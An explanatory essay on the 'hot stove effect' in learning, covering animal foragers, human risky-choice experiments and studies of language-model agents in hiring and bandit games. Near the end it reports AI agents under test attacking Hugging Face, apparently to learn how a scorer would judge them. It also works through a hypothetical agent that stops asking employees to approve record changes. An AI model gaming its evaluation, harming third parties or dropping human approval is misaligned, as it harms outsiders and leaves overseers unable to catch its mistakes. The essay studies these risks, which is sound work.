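Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, modeled a case in which error management gives no reason to prefer caution. A fox finds a series of burrows, each containing either a rabbit, worth +1, or a badger, worth -1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good surroundings and three-quarters in bad ones. The fox can find out which surroundings it is in only by digging. It learns optimally and has a 5 percent chance of dying from other causes in each round.

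After 20 burrows, 11.1 percent of the foxes in good surroundings wrongly believe they are probably in bad ones, while only 0.2 percent of the foxes in bad surroundings make the opposite mistake. The problem has the same structure as the earlier example of a good or bad option, in which learners who quit after two net losses abandon one in nine good options, also about 11.1 percent. The foxes' excess caution comes entirely from the way they learn, since a badger harms them exactly as much as a rabbit benefits them.

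Meacham and Bergstrom then let the fox listen at each burrow before deciding, because badgers tend to be noisier than rabbits. A substantial fraction of the foxes still became too cautious. A fox has to learn how much noise means danger, and one that avoids slightly noisy burrows never finds out that most of them contain rabbits.

They suggest that something similar contributes to anxiety disorders, which affect about 15 percent of people at some point in their lives. The smoke detector principle can explain why healthy anxiety causes many false alarms. It has more trouble explaining why only a minority of people are much more anxious than their circumstances warrant. Bad luck early in life could produce that difference, although the model doesn't show how much of it is due to luck. Vanlooy and colleagues likewise suggest that people with similar experiences may differ in anxiety because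 they made different choices about what to avoid. They think treatment could benefit from getting patients to give up the precautions that keep them from learning, if the findings hold for things people really fear.

Meacham and Bergstrom cite evidence that people who are not very prone to anxiety survive less well than those in the middle of the range, partly because more of them die in accidents as young adults. This suggests that a general readiness to be afraid protects people, but it doesn't show that the particular things a person has learned to avoid are the dangerous ones.

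### Early disappointment and the size of the loss

In the coin-toss example at the beginning, a learner quit once her average fell below 0. If every payoff were 1,000 times as large, the same learners would quit at the same times, because quitting depends on the order of their wins and losses.

The same learner can easily stay with a dangerous option. Suppose she gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 otherwise, for an average loss of 1.01 per try. By the rule above, she should avoid the option if the chance of the large loss is greater than 1 in 201, and here it is 1 in 100. But most learners will try it many times before they first lose.

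| Number of tries | Share of learners who have seen no loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

Learners who have seen no loss from the dangerous gamble have averaged +1 per round and have no reason to stop. Half of all learners give up the gamble that pays +11 or -9 after one try, even though it gains 1 per round on average. On the first try, a learner is 50 times as likely to drop this good gamble as the dangerous one.

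A long safe record is also weak evidence against a rare danger. If the chance of losing 200 were exactly 1 in 201, the point at which trying and declining are equally good, about one learner in 20 would get through 600 tries unharmed. With a loss of 1,000 and a chance of 1 in 1,001, the same share would get through about 3,000 tries. To know sooner whether the option is safe, a person has to learn how it works or find out about other people's accidents.

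### Options that usually pay

Denrell found that learning from experience can produce risk seeking when payoffs are negatively skewed. A much simpler learner than his shows one way this can happen. She chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a risky option. If the risky option brought a gain the last time she tried it, she takes it in the next round. If it brought a loss, she has a one-in-ten chance of taking it each round. Every option in the table has an average payoff of 0, so someone who knew the odds and cared only about averages would have no preference.

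| Payoffs of the risky option | Share of rounds in which she picks it |
|---|---|
| -1 nine times in ten, +9 otherwise | 11% |
| +1 or -1 equally often | 18% |
| +1 nine times in ten, -9 otherwise | 53% |
| +1 in 99 tries out of 100, -99 otherwise | 92% |

She avoids options with frequent small losses and favors those with rare large ones. If the loss in the last row grew from 99 to 200, she would still pick that option in 92 percent of rounds, even though she would lose an average of 1.01 per try.

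Negative skew doesn't lead every learner to seek risk. In the earlier model of risk aversion, the worse the learner thinks an option is, the longer she avoids it. If she based her belief entirely on her latest payoff, with $S=1$, she would believe the option was worth +1 until her first loss and pick it in 73 percent of rounds. The loss, a payoff of -9, would then keep her away for about 8,100 rounds, so in the long run she would almost entirely avoid the option.

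People who learn from experience often behave as if rare events mattered less than they do. In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev reported this in people who made hundreds of choices guided only by their payoffs. Ralph Hertwig, Barron, Elke Weber and Erev compared learning from experience with reading the odds in a 2004 paper, *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. One of their problems offered a sure loss of 3 or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Among people who read the odds, 36 percent chose the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned the odds by drawing sample outcomes from each option.

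Small samples explain part of this difference. Participants typically drew about 15 times in all, and someone who draws eight times from the gamble has a 43 percent chance of never seeing the loss. Sampling was free, so painful results did not limit people's experience. But small samples can't fully explain Barron and Erev's results, because their participants had time to see the rare outcomes repeatedly. If people rely mainly on their last few payoffs, they will neglect a rare loss most of the time, even after suffering it.

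Learners don't always neglect rare losses. Degoulet et al. (2024) found that rats adapted their learning to avoid rare, extreme punishments while leaving themselves some chance of rare, extreme gains. Under error management, this would be the right pattern if extreme losses did more harm than extreme gains did good, and the study shows that learning from experience can produce it. But someone who has never experienced a rare loss, and has no other way of knowing about it, can't give it the right weight however they learn.

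### Correction through loss

Learners correct an overestimate by trying the option again. A few ordinary dinners are enough to correct an overestimate of a restaurant, but when an option carries a rare disaster, the learner has to experience the disaster.

If she keeps trying the option that yields +1 or -200 until her first loss, she wins 99 times on average before it comes, for an average total of -101. If the loss comes on her 50th try, her average drops from +1 to about -3, well below the true value of -1.01, and she quits. She is right to quit and avoids the option from then on, but she has already taken the loss that caution should have prevented.

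A learner can risk this kind of correction if she can recover from the loss. Meacham and Bergstrom assume that badgers injure the fox without killing it, and the low share of overconfident foxes depends on that assumption. If badgers were always fatal, a fox that kept digging in bad surroundings would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving five burrows. The few survivors would have found five rabbits and no badgers. If they started with even odds and judged only by what they had found, they would put the odds at 243 to one that their surroundings were good. Every fox that met a badger would be dead, so no living fox could have become too pessimistic by meeting one.

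The firms that closed after a loss in the earlier example posed the same problem for anyone studying the survivors. The problem is more basic for an individual learner, who can learn from experience that she has overrated an option only if choosing it leaves her able to choose again.

### Animals in changed surroundings

Natural selection can adapt a species to dangers that no individual survives to learn about. Australian bush rats, for example, respond more strongly to an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they already know. But such responses fit the conditions in which they evolved, and people have changed those conditions quickly.

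Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, review what happens when an animal's old responses no longer suit its surroundings. Some animals avoid things that would benefit them, such as high-quality restored habitats or harmless new foods. Others approach things that harm them. Predators eat poisonous cane toads, insects lay eggs on invasive plants, and seabirds swallow plastic because it gives off a chemical they associate with food. The review doesn't establish whether harmful approach or needless avoidance is more common.

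An animal can avoid something good, as a hot stove learner does, without ever having had a bad experience with it, because some species inherit a strong reluctance to try new things. Greggor and colleagues expect that a species that evolved among many poisonous prey would be unlikely to sample a new, edible one. The animal then misses out on food because of a caution that used to match a real danger.

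Animals that approach something harmful face different obstacles to learning. Some die on the first attempt. Others never see the result, like a frog that leaves her eggs in a pond that later dries up. An animal may also mistake a series of bad results for bad luck if its food has always varied in quality.

Learning can even lead an animal toward harm. Gannets, a kind of seabird, learn that they can easily eat the fish that fishing boats throw away. These fish are poor food for their chicks, but each visit to a boat rewards the adult at once, so it has little reason to stop. The feedback is accurate about the adult's own meal but doesn't include the harm to its chicks.

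Northern quolls, small marsupial predators in Australia, show how a bad experience can protect an animal from something worse. A large cane toad contains enough poison to kill a quoll, while a small one can be merely unpleasant. According to Greggor and colleagues, a quoll that survives eating a small toad then avoids large ones as well. Like the forager who gave up all red berries, the quoll generalizes from a single bad result, but the options it rules out without trying are deadly. This protects the quoll only if it eats a small toad first, because a large one would kill it.

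## Exploration by language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. An AI agent built on one turns the model's output into actions, such as hiring an applicant or running code, and receives a report of the results. It usually learns only how its own choices turned out, so it could fall into the same traps as a person. In experiments so far, when these agents neglected an option, it was mostly because another had succeeded first. There is less evidence that they avoid an option after it fails.

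### Learning from a written record

The numbers that make up a trained model, called its parameters, normally stay fixed while an agent works. The agent can still learn from experience because each new request to the model contains a record of what has happened so far. If the agent has tried an option twice and won once, the next request lists both tries and their results, which affect the model's next choice. Researchers call this in-context learning.

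The agent's record of past results is complete unless its designers shorten it, so a bad result from the first round can still affect its choice in the fiftieth. A person might have forgotten the result by then, which would weaken the hot stove effect. But the agent can't keep avoiding an option because of a result that is no longer in its record, so the avoidance ends when it starts a new task with an empty record. A hundred copies of one model, each with its own record, may each come to avoid a different option. An agent whose memory carries over between tasks can keep avoiding the same options.

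### The hiring game with language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 16 models play the Toma City hiring game with 40 vacancies and a 90 percent success rate. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash (1.5, 2.0 and 2.5), five of Meta's Llama models, two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 30 times with each style of prompt.

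The 20 jobs fall into four types, and Wu and colleagues measured how strongly a player sorted the groups into them. If $p_{gj}$ is the share of group $g$'s jobs that are of type $j$, the spread of that group's jobs is

$$H_g=-\sum_j p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}$$

The spread is 0 if all the group's jobs are of one type and 2 if they are divided evenly among the four types. The sorting score is 2 minus the average spread.

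| Who assigned the jobs | Sorting score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, so chance makes the mix of job types uneven. If each group has one main type of job and the rest of its jobs are spread evenly over the other three types, a score of 0.84 means that about 76 percent of a group's jobs are of its main type, and a score of 1.39 means about 90 percent.

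Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, and so have more reason to repeat a success. But a low score does not always mean that a model explored well. Claude 3 Haiku must have scored below random assignment, and an agent that gave every job to Tufas would score about 0, because Tufas would be spread evenly over the four job types.

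A model might also start the game with ideas about which names suit which jobs. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave five of the models single vacancies with no record, and combined 400 such choices for each model and style of prompt. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They concluded that the models had no such associations because every score was below 0.25, but that is the random score for 40 choices. Random assignment of 400 would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 0.23, when answering directly, and its assignments in that condition also varied least between runs of the full game. Its very high sorting score in the full game was therefore probably due in part to associations it started with. Most of the other models assigned the groups quite differently in each run, as expected if they were reacting to what happened in that run.

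When given real ethnic groups and jobs commonly associated with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sorted strongly, but in much the same way each time. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to stereotypes the models already had.

### Early success or early failure

Tech Brew gives an example from the hiring game that looks like a hot stove effect. After a hire failed as a doctor by chance, a model avoided hiring members of that person's group as doctors and hired them as janitors instead.

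Most of the sorting can't have started this way, because failures are too rare. With ten vacancies for each type of job and a 90 percent success rate, a player sees about one failure per type in the whole game. Suppose an agent hires at random but stops considering a group for a type of job after that group fails in it once. Even if the agent excluded a different group from each type of job from the first round, the sorting score would be only about 0.6, including the unevenness due to chance.

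An agent would score about 1.3 on average, close to the advanced models' 1.39, if it picked a group at random for the first vacancy of each type and kept hiring from that group for that type regardless of the results. Staying with an early choice is therefore enough to produce nearly all of the sorting, without any reaction to failure. Wu and colleagues did not report how often models dropped a group after a failure or kept one after a success, so how much each behavior contributed is unknown.

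In another version of the game, hires succeeded only 10 percent of the time. Most models then sorted the groups less, especially when they reasoned step by step, as one would expect if early successes had been leading them to repeat their choices. But Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly. An agent that avoided whatever had just failed would have moved from group to group, since nearly every hire failed. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell to 0.31 when it reasoned step by step.

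GPT-4o had scored below random assignment in this harder game when it answered directly, so Wu and colleagues retested the model with more realistic success rates. They set the rates by asking GPT-4o what percentage of people could succeed at each job, and its answers ranged from 6 to 87 percent. Its score rose to 0.82, or 0.60 with step-by-step reasoning.

Sorting does not lower the player's score when the groups are equally good, so Wu and colleagues also tried a game in which the groups differed. Each group succeeded 90 percent of the time at one type of job and 85, 80 and 75 percent of the time at the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, and they did no better after 80 rounds.

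Wu and colleagues blame the influence of early feedback, but the differences between groups would be hard for anyone to detect. An agent that tried every group equally often in every type of job, then named the group with the most successes, would be right about 33 percent of the time after 40 rounds and 39 percent after 80. The models did worse than this agent, but the gap was smaller than the one between the models and an agent with perfect knowledge.

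### Getting the models to spread their hires

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of most advanced models in the ordinary game, but the drop was often too small to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had even less effect. Wu and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for four models, and only Qwen 2.5 72B sorted significantly less, with a score of 0.91.

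This makes sense if the models were already almost certain what to answer. If a model gives one of the four groups a 99.9 percent chance at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 still leaves that group with 98.6 percent. A higher temperature has much effect only when the model is undecided.

Sorting also persisted when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash played through ReAct, a common way of building agents that alternates reasoning with actions. In two other settings, the average score was 1.13 when models assigned refugees to cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps. Telling the models each refugee's age and education reduced the average score by 0.70, while telling them irrelevant features, hair color and tattoo shape, reduced it by 0.42. A model that has more features to consider can find other explanations for a success or failure.

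Asking the models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, had mixed results. A stated reward for diversity worked much better. The first hire from a group for a type of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, the third earned a third of a point, and so on. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the groups less than random assignment would.

The bonus changes which choices earn the most points. In the ordinary game, a player earns about 36 points on average whether or not it sorts the groups. With the bonus, a player that spreads its hires evenly earns about 63, and one that keeps a single group for each type of job earns about 48. The result shows that the models can vary their choices when variety earns points, but not that they would do so in order to learn. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus can lower the success rate when some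 groups are better suited to some jobs, because it keeps rewarding variety after the player could have learned which group is best.

### Trying too few buttons

The options in the hiring game were social groups. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also explore too little with other kinds of options, using bandit problems in which a model presses colored buttons for rewards. They mainly used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

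With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40 percent of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten rounds. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of them. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried at most 45 percent, though 50 rounds were enough to press every button twice.

The larger models mostly chose greedily, pressing whichever of the tried buttons had given the best results. Their neglect of the untried buttons was too little exploration rather than a hot stove effect, because those buttons had given no bad results. But greedy choice among the tried buttons can produce the effect, as it did in the simulations by Nie and colleagues. The share of buttons tried doesn't measure how often this happened.

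The smallest model instead tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its record, even if that button gave low rewards. Such a model will keep choosing a bad option if it has chosen it often enough before, which is the opposite of the hot stove effect, where a learner avoids an option after a bad result.

Schmied and colleagues found that the largest model's written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in 64 percent of those cases the model still chose greedily, so poor reasoning was not its main obstacle. Further training with rewards from the task made the models explore more and brought their choices closer to their reasoning, although they still explored less well than a good bandit algorithm.

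A simpler remedy is to make the agent try every button once before it chooses freely. This prevents the agent from settling on an early success without trying the other buttons, but it doesn't remove the hot stove effect, because one try is a poor guide to a button's value. If the best button gives a reward 70 percent of the time, it will fail on its one guaranteed try in 30 percent of runs, and a greedy agent may never press it again.

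Wu and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that models tend to settle too soon, fixating on the first option that brings a reward: *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy and others, 2024), *Large language models think too fast to explore effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025), and work by Schmied and colleagues. This again differs from the hot stove effect, in which an agent avoids an option after a bad outcome.

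### After a win and after a loss

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how models react to failures. Each model chose between two planets 250 times and won or lost 100 coins on each visit. At any time, either visits to one planet won 80 percent of the time and visits to the other 20 percent, or visits to both won half the time. The odds changed once a model had mostly chosen the target planet, normally the better one, or after 16 rounds if it had not. The models were told that the better planet might change several times.

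Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, all newer than the models in the hiring game, and ran each 200 times on each of two schedules. After a win, all three chose the same planet again more than 93 percent of the time. The table shows how they reacted to losses when the odds changed in random order, along with human results from an earlier experiment.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old best planet after a reversal | Wins |
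|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually stayed with a planet after a loss, unlike the cat that left the hot stove lid after one burn. If every loss has the same effect, GPT-5.2 would stay through three losses in a row about half the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 89 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for people.

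A weak reaction to losses can be reasonable, because even the better planet results in a loss one time in five. Gemini-3-Flash won almost as often as people did. But DeepSeek-V3.2 won fewer than the 125 times that a player choosing by coin toss would win on average. Players who stick with a losing choice do badly under these rules, because the odds change soon after a good choice but can stay the same for 16 rounds after a bad one. When the odds changed in a fixed order, DeepSeek-V3.2 won only 84 times.

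Wang and colleagues then fitted learning models to the choices to explain this persistence. These work like the earlier models of risk aversion, except that the weight on a new result can differ for wins and losses. For DeepSeek-V3.2 under the fixed order, the weight was 0.42 after a win and 0.03 after a loss, so losses had hardly any effect. For Gemini-3-Flash, the two weights were almost equal, and the model persisted because it closely followed even small differences in value.

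In an extended version of the learning model, a win on one planet also lowers the value of the other. Under the fixed order, the fitted effect was about twice as strong in GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash as in people. With the parameters fitted to GPT-5.2, five wins in a row on one planet raise its value from 0 to 0.78 and lower the other's to -0.73, where -1 means a certain loss. The agent would then avoid the other planet without ever having lost there.

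Lowering the other planet's value makes sense in this task because one planet usually gets worse as the other gets better. If the options were unrelated, lowering the value of one after a success with the other would make its estimate too low. Wang and colleagues caution that the fitted numbers describe patterns of choice, not what happens inside a model.

These results count against a strong hot stove effect in the three models, but they don't rule out a weak one. GPT-5.2 left a planet after 21 percent of losses and fewer than 7 percent of wins, so bad results reduced how much it sampled an option. In Denrell's two-period model, any such difference makes the average estimate too low. The reversal task can't show whether the models would keep such an underestimate, because the planets changed and the models had been told to expect it.

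### A more direct test

Experimenters can test for avoidance more directly with a language model than with a person, because the model's past is text they can edit. They could give copies of the same model records that differ only in whether the first try of option A won or lost, then let the copies choose among stable options. If there is a hot stove effect, copies with the early loss should try A less often and still underestimate its payoff when asked.

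To detect lock-in on success, the experimenters would keep A's record the same and change option B's first result from a loss to a win. If the model then neglects A, B's win led to the neglect. Showing the model A's forgone payoffs should correct its estimate of A in both cases, if the model uses them. If it keeps choosing B once that estimate is accurate, the cause is how it acts on its estimates, as with the Gemma model that reasoned correctly and then chose greedily.

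## Whether an AI agent that stops experimenting errs safely

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's computers tries a new backup tool, gets two bad results and never uses the tool again. The tool may have been perfectly good. People who worry about what AI agents might do could still find this reassuring, because an agent that gives up too easily seems less likely to cause harm than one that keeps trying things. The argument for being reassured has five premises:

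1. The lasting errors of an agent that stops experimenting are underestimates, because it keeps using, and so keeps testing, whatever it overrates.
2. An agent that underestimates an option refrains from using it.
3. Refraining, which is the agent's default action, does no harm.
4. Missing a benefit costs less than the harm that trying could do.
5. If the agent was wrong, people can find the error later and correct it.

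If all five are true, an agent in a learning trap misses opportunities but doesn't endanger anyone, and its developers should hesitate before making it explore more.

### The danger of trying everything

The argument is most persuasive where nobody can undo the harm. Most learning theory assumes that a learner can make up for any mistake by doing better later, so an algorithm can safely try every possible behavior. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterward. They describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions. One brings high rewards forever and the other low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from what it knows. Either action could be the good one, so the agent has a reason to try each,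 but trying either could leave it with low rewards forever.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. In any computable world, such an agent's choices eventually become as good as possible from the situation it is then in. To achieve this, it has to keep trying everything. Suppose it gives up on a course of action after 1,000 failed tries. In another possible world, identical so far, the next try would bring the highest reward forever. The agent would do badly in that world because it had given up, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

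An agent that keeps trying something with even a small fixed chance of destroying it will eventually be destroyed. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per try, 37 percent of agents survive 1,000 tries and about 1 in 22,000 survive 10,000. Such an agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to do anything that might destroy it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Their proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop experimenting. They add that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

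Cohen and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, called Mentee, explored only by handing control to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps and earned more than both the mentor and the other three agents.

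Exploration can hurt others too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would judge them.

All this is good evidence that unlimited exploration is dangerous, but an agent that stops exploring isn't necessarily safe. Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that even Mentee is safe at that point. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it acts on what it has learned, it may generalize badly and destroy itself.

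Cohen and colleagues also discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, gives each a prior probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study how an ideal learner would behave. AIXI may stop exploring at some point, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable given the dangers.

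In their worked example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent considers these equally likely. At the start, the chance that the date has already come is one in four, so the second action is worth trying. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Trying it again would then yield an average of at most 0.46 per round, less than the 0.5 from the steady action, so the agent stops trying it.

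The agent is right to stop, but not because experimenting is dangerous, since a failed try loses only half a point. The agent would stop at the same moment even if the steady action were slowly harming someone, as long as the harm did not lower its own rewards.

### Caution about the new and caution about the disappointing

Developers could also make an agent pessimistic on purpose. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers only the most probable worlds it might be in, enough of them to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief. It then picks the plan whose worst result among those worlds is best. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

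Suppose this agent can take a sure payoff of 0.5 or try a new tool. It assigns a 90 percent probability to a world where the tool pays 1 and 10 percent to one where it pays 0. The agent has to consider enough worlds to cover 95 percent of its belief, so it considers both. The worst result of trying the tool is then 0, and the agent declines, although the tool's expected payoff is 0.9.

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a new kind of event before its mentor does. The developers don't have to list the disasters they fear, but they do have to set the pessimism high enough. If the agent in the example assigned a 97 percent probability to the world with the good tool, it would ignore the other world and try the tool, however bad the result might be in that other world.

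This is a better case for caution than the hot stove effect provides, because the pessimistic agent is wary of anything new. A hot stove learner comes to expect little from whatever has disappointed it, which can make new things look better. If it values two familiar tools at -2 and -1 and expects 0 from one that nobody has tried, it will pick the untried tool. The pessimistic agent also relies on a mentor to try things for it. Without a mentor, nothing in Cohen and Hutter's guarantee would let the agent discover that its caution was excessive. They also cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

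### Stopping on good results

The claim that lasting errors are underestimates depends on the agent stopping because of bad results. But an agent can also stop testing an option because of good results, as doctors do when they end a trial early because the treatment appears to work.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoices and checks each one for mistakes, but stops checking if the first five are correct. If one invoice in ten is wrong, there is a 59 percent chance that the agent finds no mistake in the first five. It then believes that the supplier is perfectly reliable and pays every wrong invoice from then on. Using an option corrects an overestimate only if the agent sees the results, and this agent no longer checks them. Even an agent that sees every result can overrate an option for a long time if the only danger is a rare disaster, as with a gamble that usually pays 1 and occasionally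 loses 200.

An option the agent has never tried is different, because no experience has pushed its estimate up or down. The agent has only its starting belief, which may be too high or too low. If the belief is too high, the agent will probably try the option at some point and find out. If the option is dangerous, trying it is the mistake the argument was supposed to rule out.

The bias in Denrell's model also reverses when an agent most often checks the options it thinks are worst. For example, an AI agent with limited time for safety inspections might mainly visit factories with bad records, and it would then be too optimistic on average.

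### What the agent does instead

An agent that gives up an option doesn't necessarily do less, because it usually has a job to finish and has to use something else. In the earlier example of a good or bad option, the index was 0.089 for an untried option and -0.177 for one that had just failed. An optimal learner with several untried options therefore responds to a failure by trying the next one, and goes back to the sure payoff only when none are left.

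Suppose ten backup tools are available and each is equally likely to be good or bad. With a discount factor of 1/2, the learner has a one-in-three chance of staying with any tool she tries, so she tries about three on average before settling on one. If each new tool might damage the company's files, quickly abandoning tools exposes the files to more danger than staying with the first would.

The default action may also be the dangerous one. For example, an agent that edits a company's customer records might be able to ask an employee to approve a change first. The figures here are made up for illustration. Half of the employees give helpful answers three times in four, and the other half only one time in four. A helpful answer is worth +1 to the agent, an unhelpful one is worth -1 because of the delay, and making the change without asking is worth 0. The agent doesn't know which kind of employee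 it has.

These payoffs are the same as in the good-or-bad example, where optimal learners with a discount factor of 1/2 abandon a third of good options. So among agents with a helpful employee, one in three permanently stops asking, usually after a single unhelpful answer. It then changes the records on its own, as it would have done if it had no option to ask.

This agent gave up a safeguard when it stopped asking employees, although an observer who recorded only payoffs would call it cautious for exchanging a variable option for a sure one. Suppose 600 agents have helpful employees, each agent makes 100 changes, and 2 percent of the changes would damage the records. If the employees would catch all of these, the 200 agents that stop asking make about 390 damaging changes that the employees would have prevented.

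The illustration applies only to agents that can decide when to ask. If the software blocks every change until someone approves it, the agent has to ask even if it expects the employee to be unhelpful. Agents that expect a longer job are also less likely to stop asking. With a discount factor of 0.9, only one in nine would stop asking a helpful employee.

An agent may be even more likely to stop asking for approval when most of the answers make no difference. Suppose the employee says yes 99 times out of 100, and each time the delay causes a loss of 1. The other time, the employee stops a mistake that would have caused a loss of 200, for a net gain of 199 after the delay. Asking yields an average gain of 1, yet an agent that quits when its average falls below 0 has a 99 percent chance of quitting after its first question.

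An agent can ask a mentor for help less often over time without being in a trap. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't keep asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which shrinks quickly. A 99.9 percent chance in each round leaves only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. But they also found that if an agent could learn the mentor's way of acting in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, it can also learn it where catastrophes are possible, and gradually stop asking.

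Plaut and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to agents that must also earn rewards where mistakes can be irreversible. Their agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one situation is a fair guide to similar ones. It asks less often over time because fewer situations are unfamiliar. The agent that edits records, however, stopped asking because of a bad first impression of an employee, so it would also fail to ask when something unfamiliar came up.

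### An ideal agent that never changes course

AIXI can also fail to experiment because of its prior rather than past disappointments. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a sufficiently strange prior, which they call dogmatic, will keep AIXI on almost any course of action, good or bad.

Rewards in their proof range from 0 to 1. Pick any course that a computer program could follow. The dogmatic prior gives a great deal of weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to that course but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the course, this punishing world predicts exactly the same results as an ordinary one, so no result can make it more or less likely. Its share of the agent's belief stays at

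$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets how strong the prior is. Departing from the course can therefore be worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. As long as the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from the course, it stays.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent is 91 percent sure that any departure from its current course would bring eternal punishment. It therefore expects a reward of at most 0.09 from departing, so it stays on the course, where it expects 0.11. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent predicting a sequence of ones and zeros. The prior can keep it using a method that is right only a third of the time, although tossing a coin would be right half the time. In a bandit problem, the agent can get stuck on any option whose average reward is above zero.

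The agent has never departed from the course, so its pessimism comes entirely from its prior rather than from bad experience. This isn't a hot stove effect, but in both cases the agent learns only about what it does, and so never gets the evidence that would correct its pessimism.

Leike and Hutter's result is still a problem for the premise that refraining is harmless. Their agent expects to do worse if it departs from its course, whether or not that course harms people. It will therefore keep harming them as long as the course brings it a modest reward.

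The dogmatic prior is an extreme case, and Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural. The threat of punishment also doesn't affect an agent that cares only about its next reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result and notes that adding good exploration, such as Thompson sampling, eases the problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling repeatedly picks a possible world at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. Eventually it will pick a world without the punishment and discover that departing is safe. But the Thompson sampling agent is one of the three that fell into traps on Cohen and colleagues' grid, so exploration that frees an agent from a dogmatic prior can also lead it into traps.

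### Who pays for a missed benefit

A missed benefit is often less serious than a harm. If one person bears both, she can compare them and decide how cautious to be, but an AI agent often works for one party while its choices affect another.

Hiring is the clearest example. If an employer's agent stops hiring from a capable group of applicants, the employer loses almost nothing when the other groups are just as good, as they were in the hiring game that Wu and colleagues gave to language models. The excluded applicants do lose, but the agent's record of payoffs doesn't include their losses, so those losses can't lead it to explore more.

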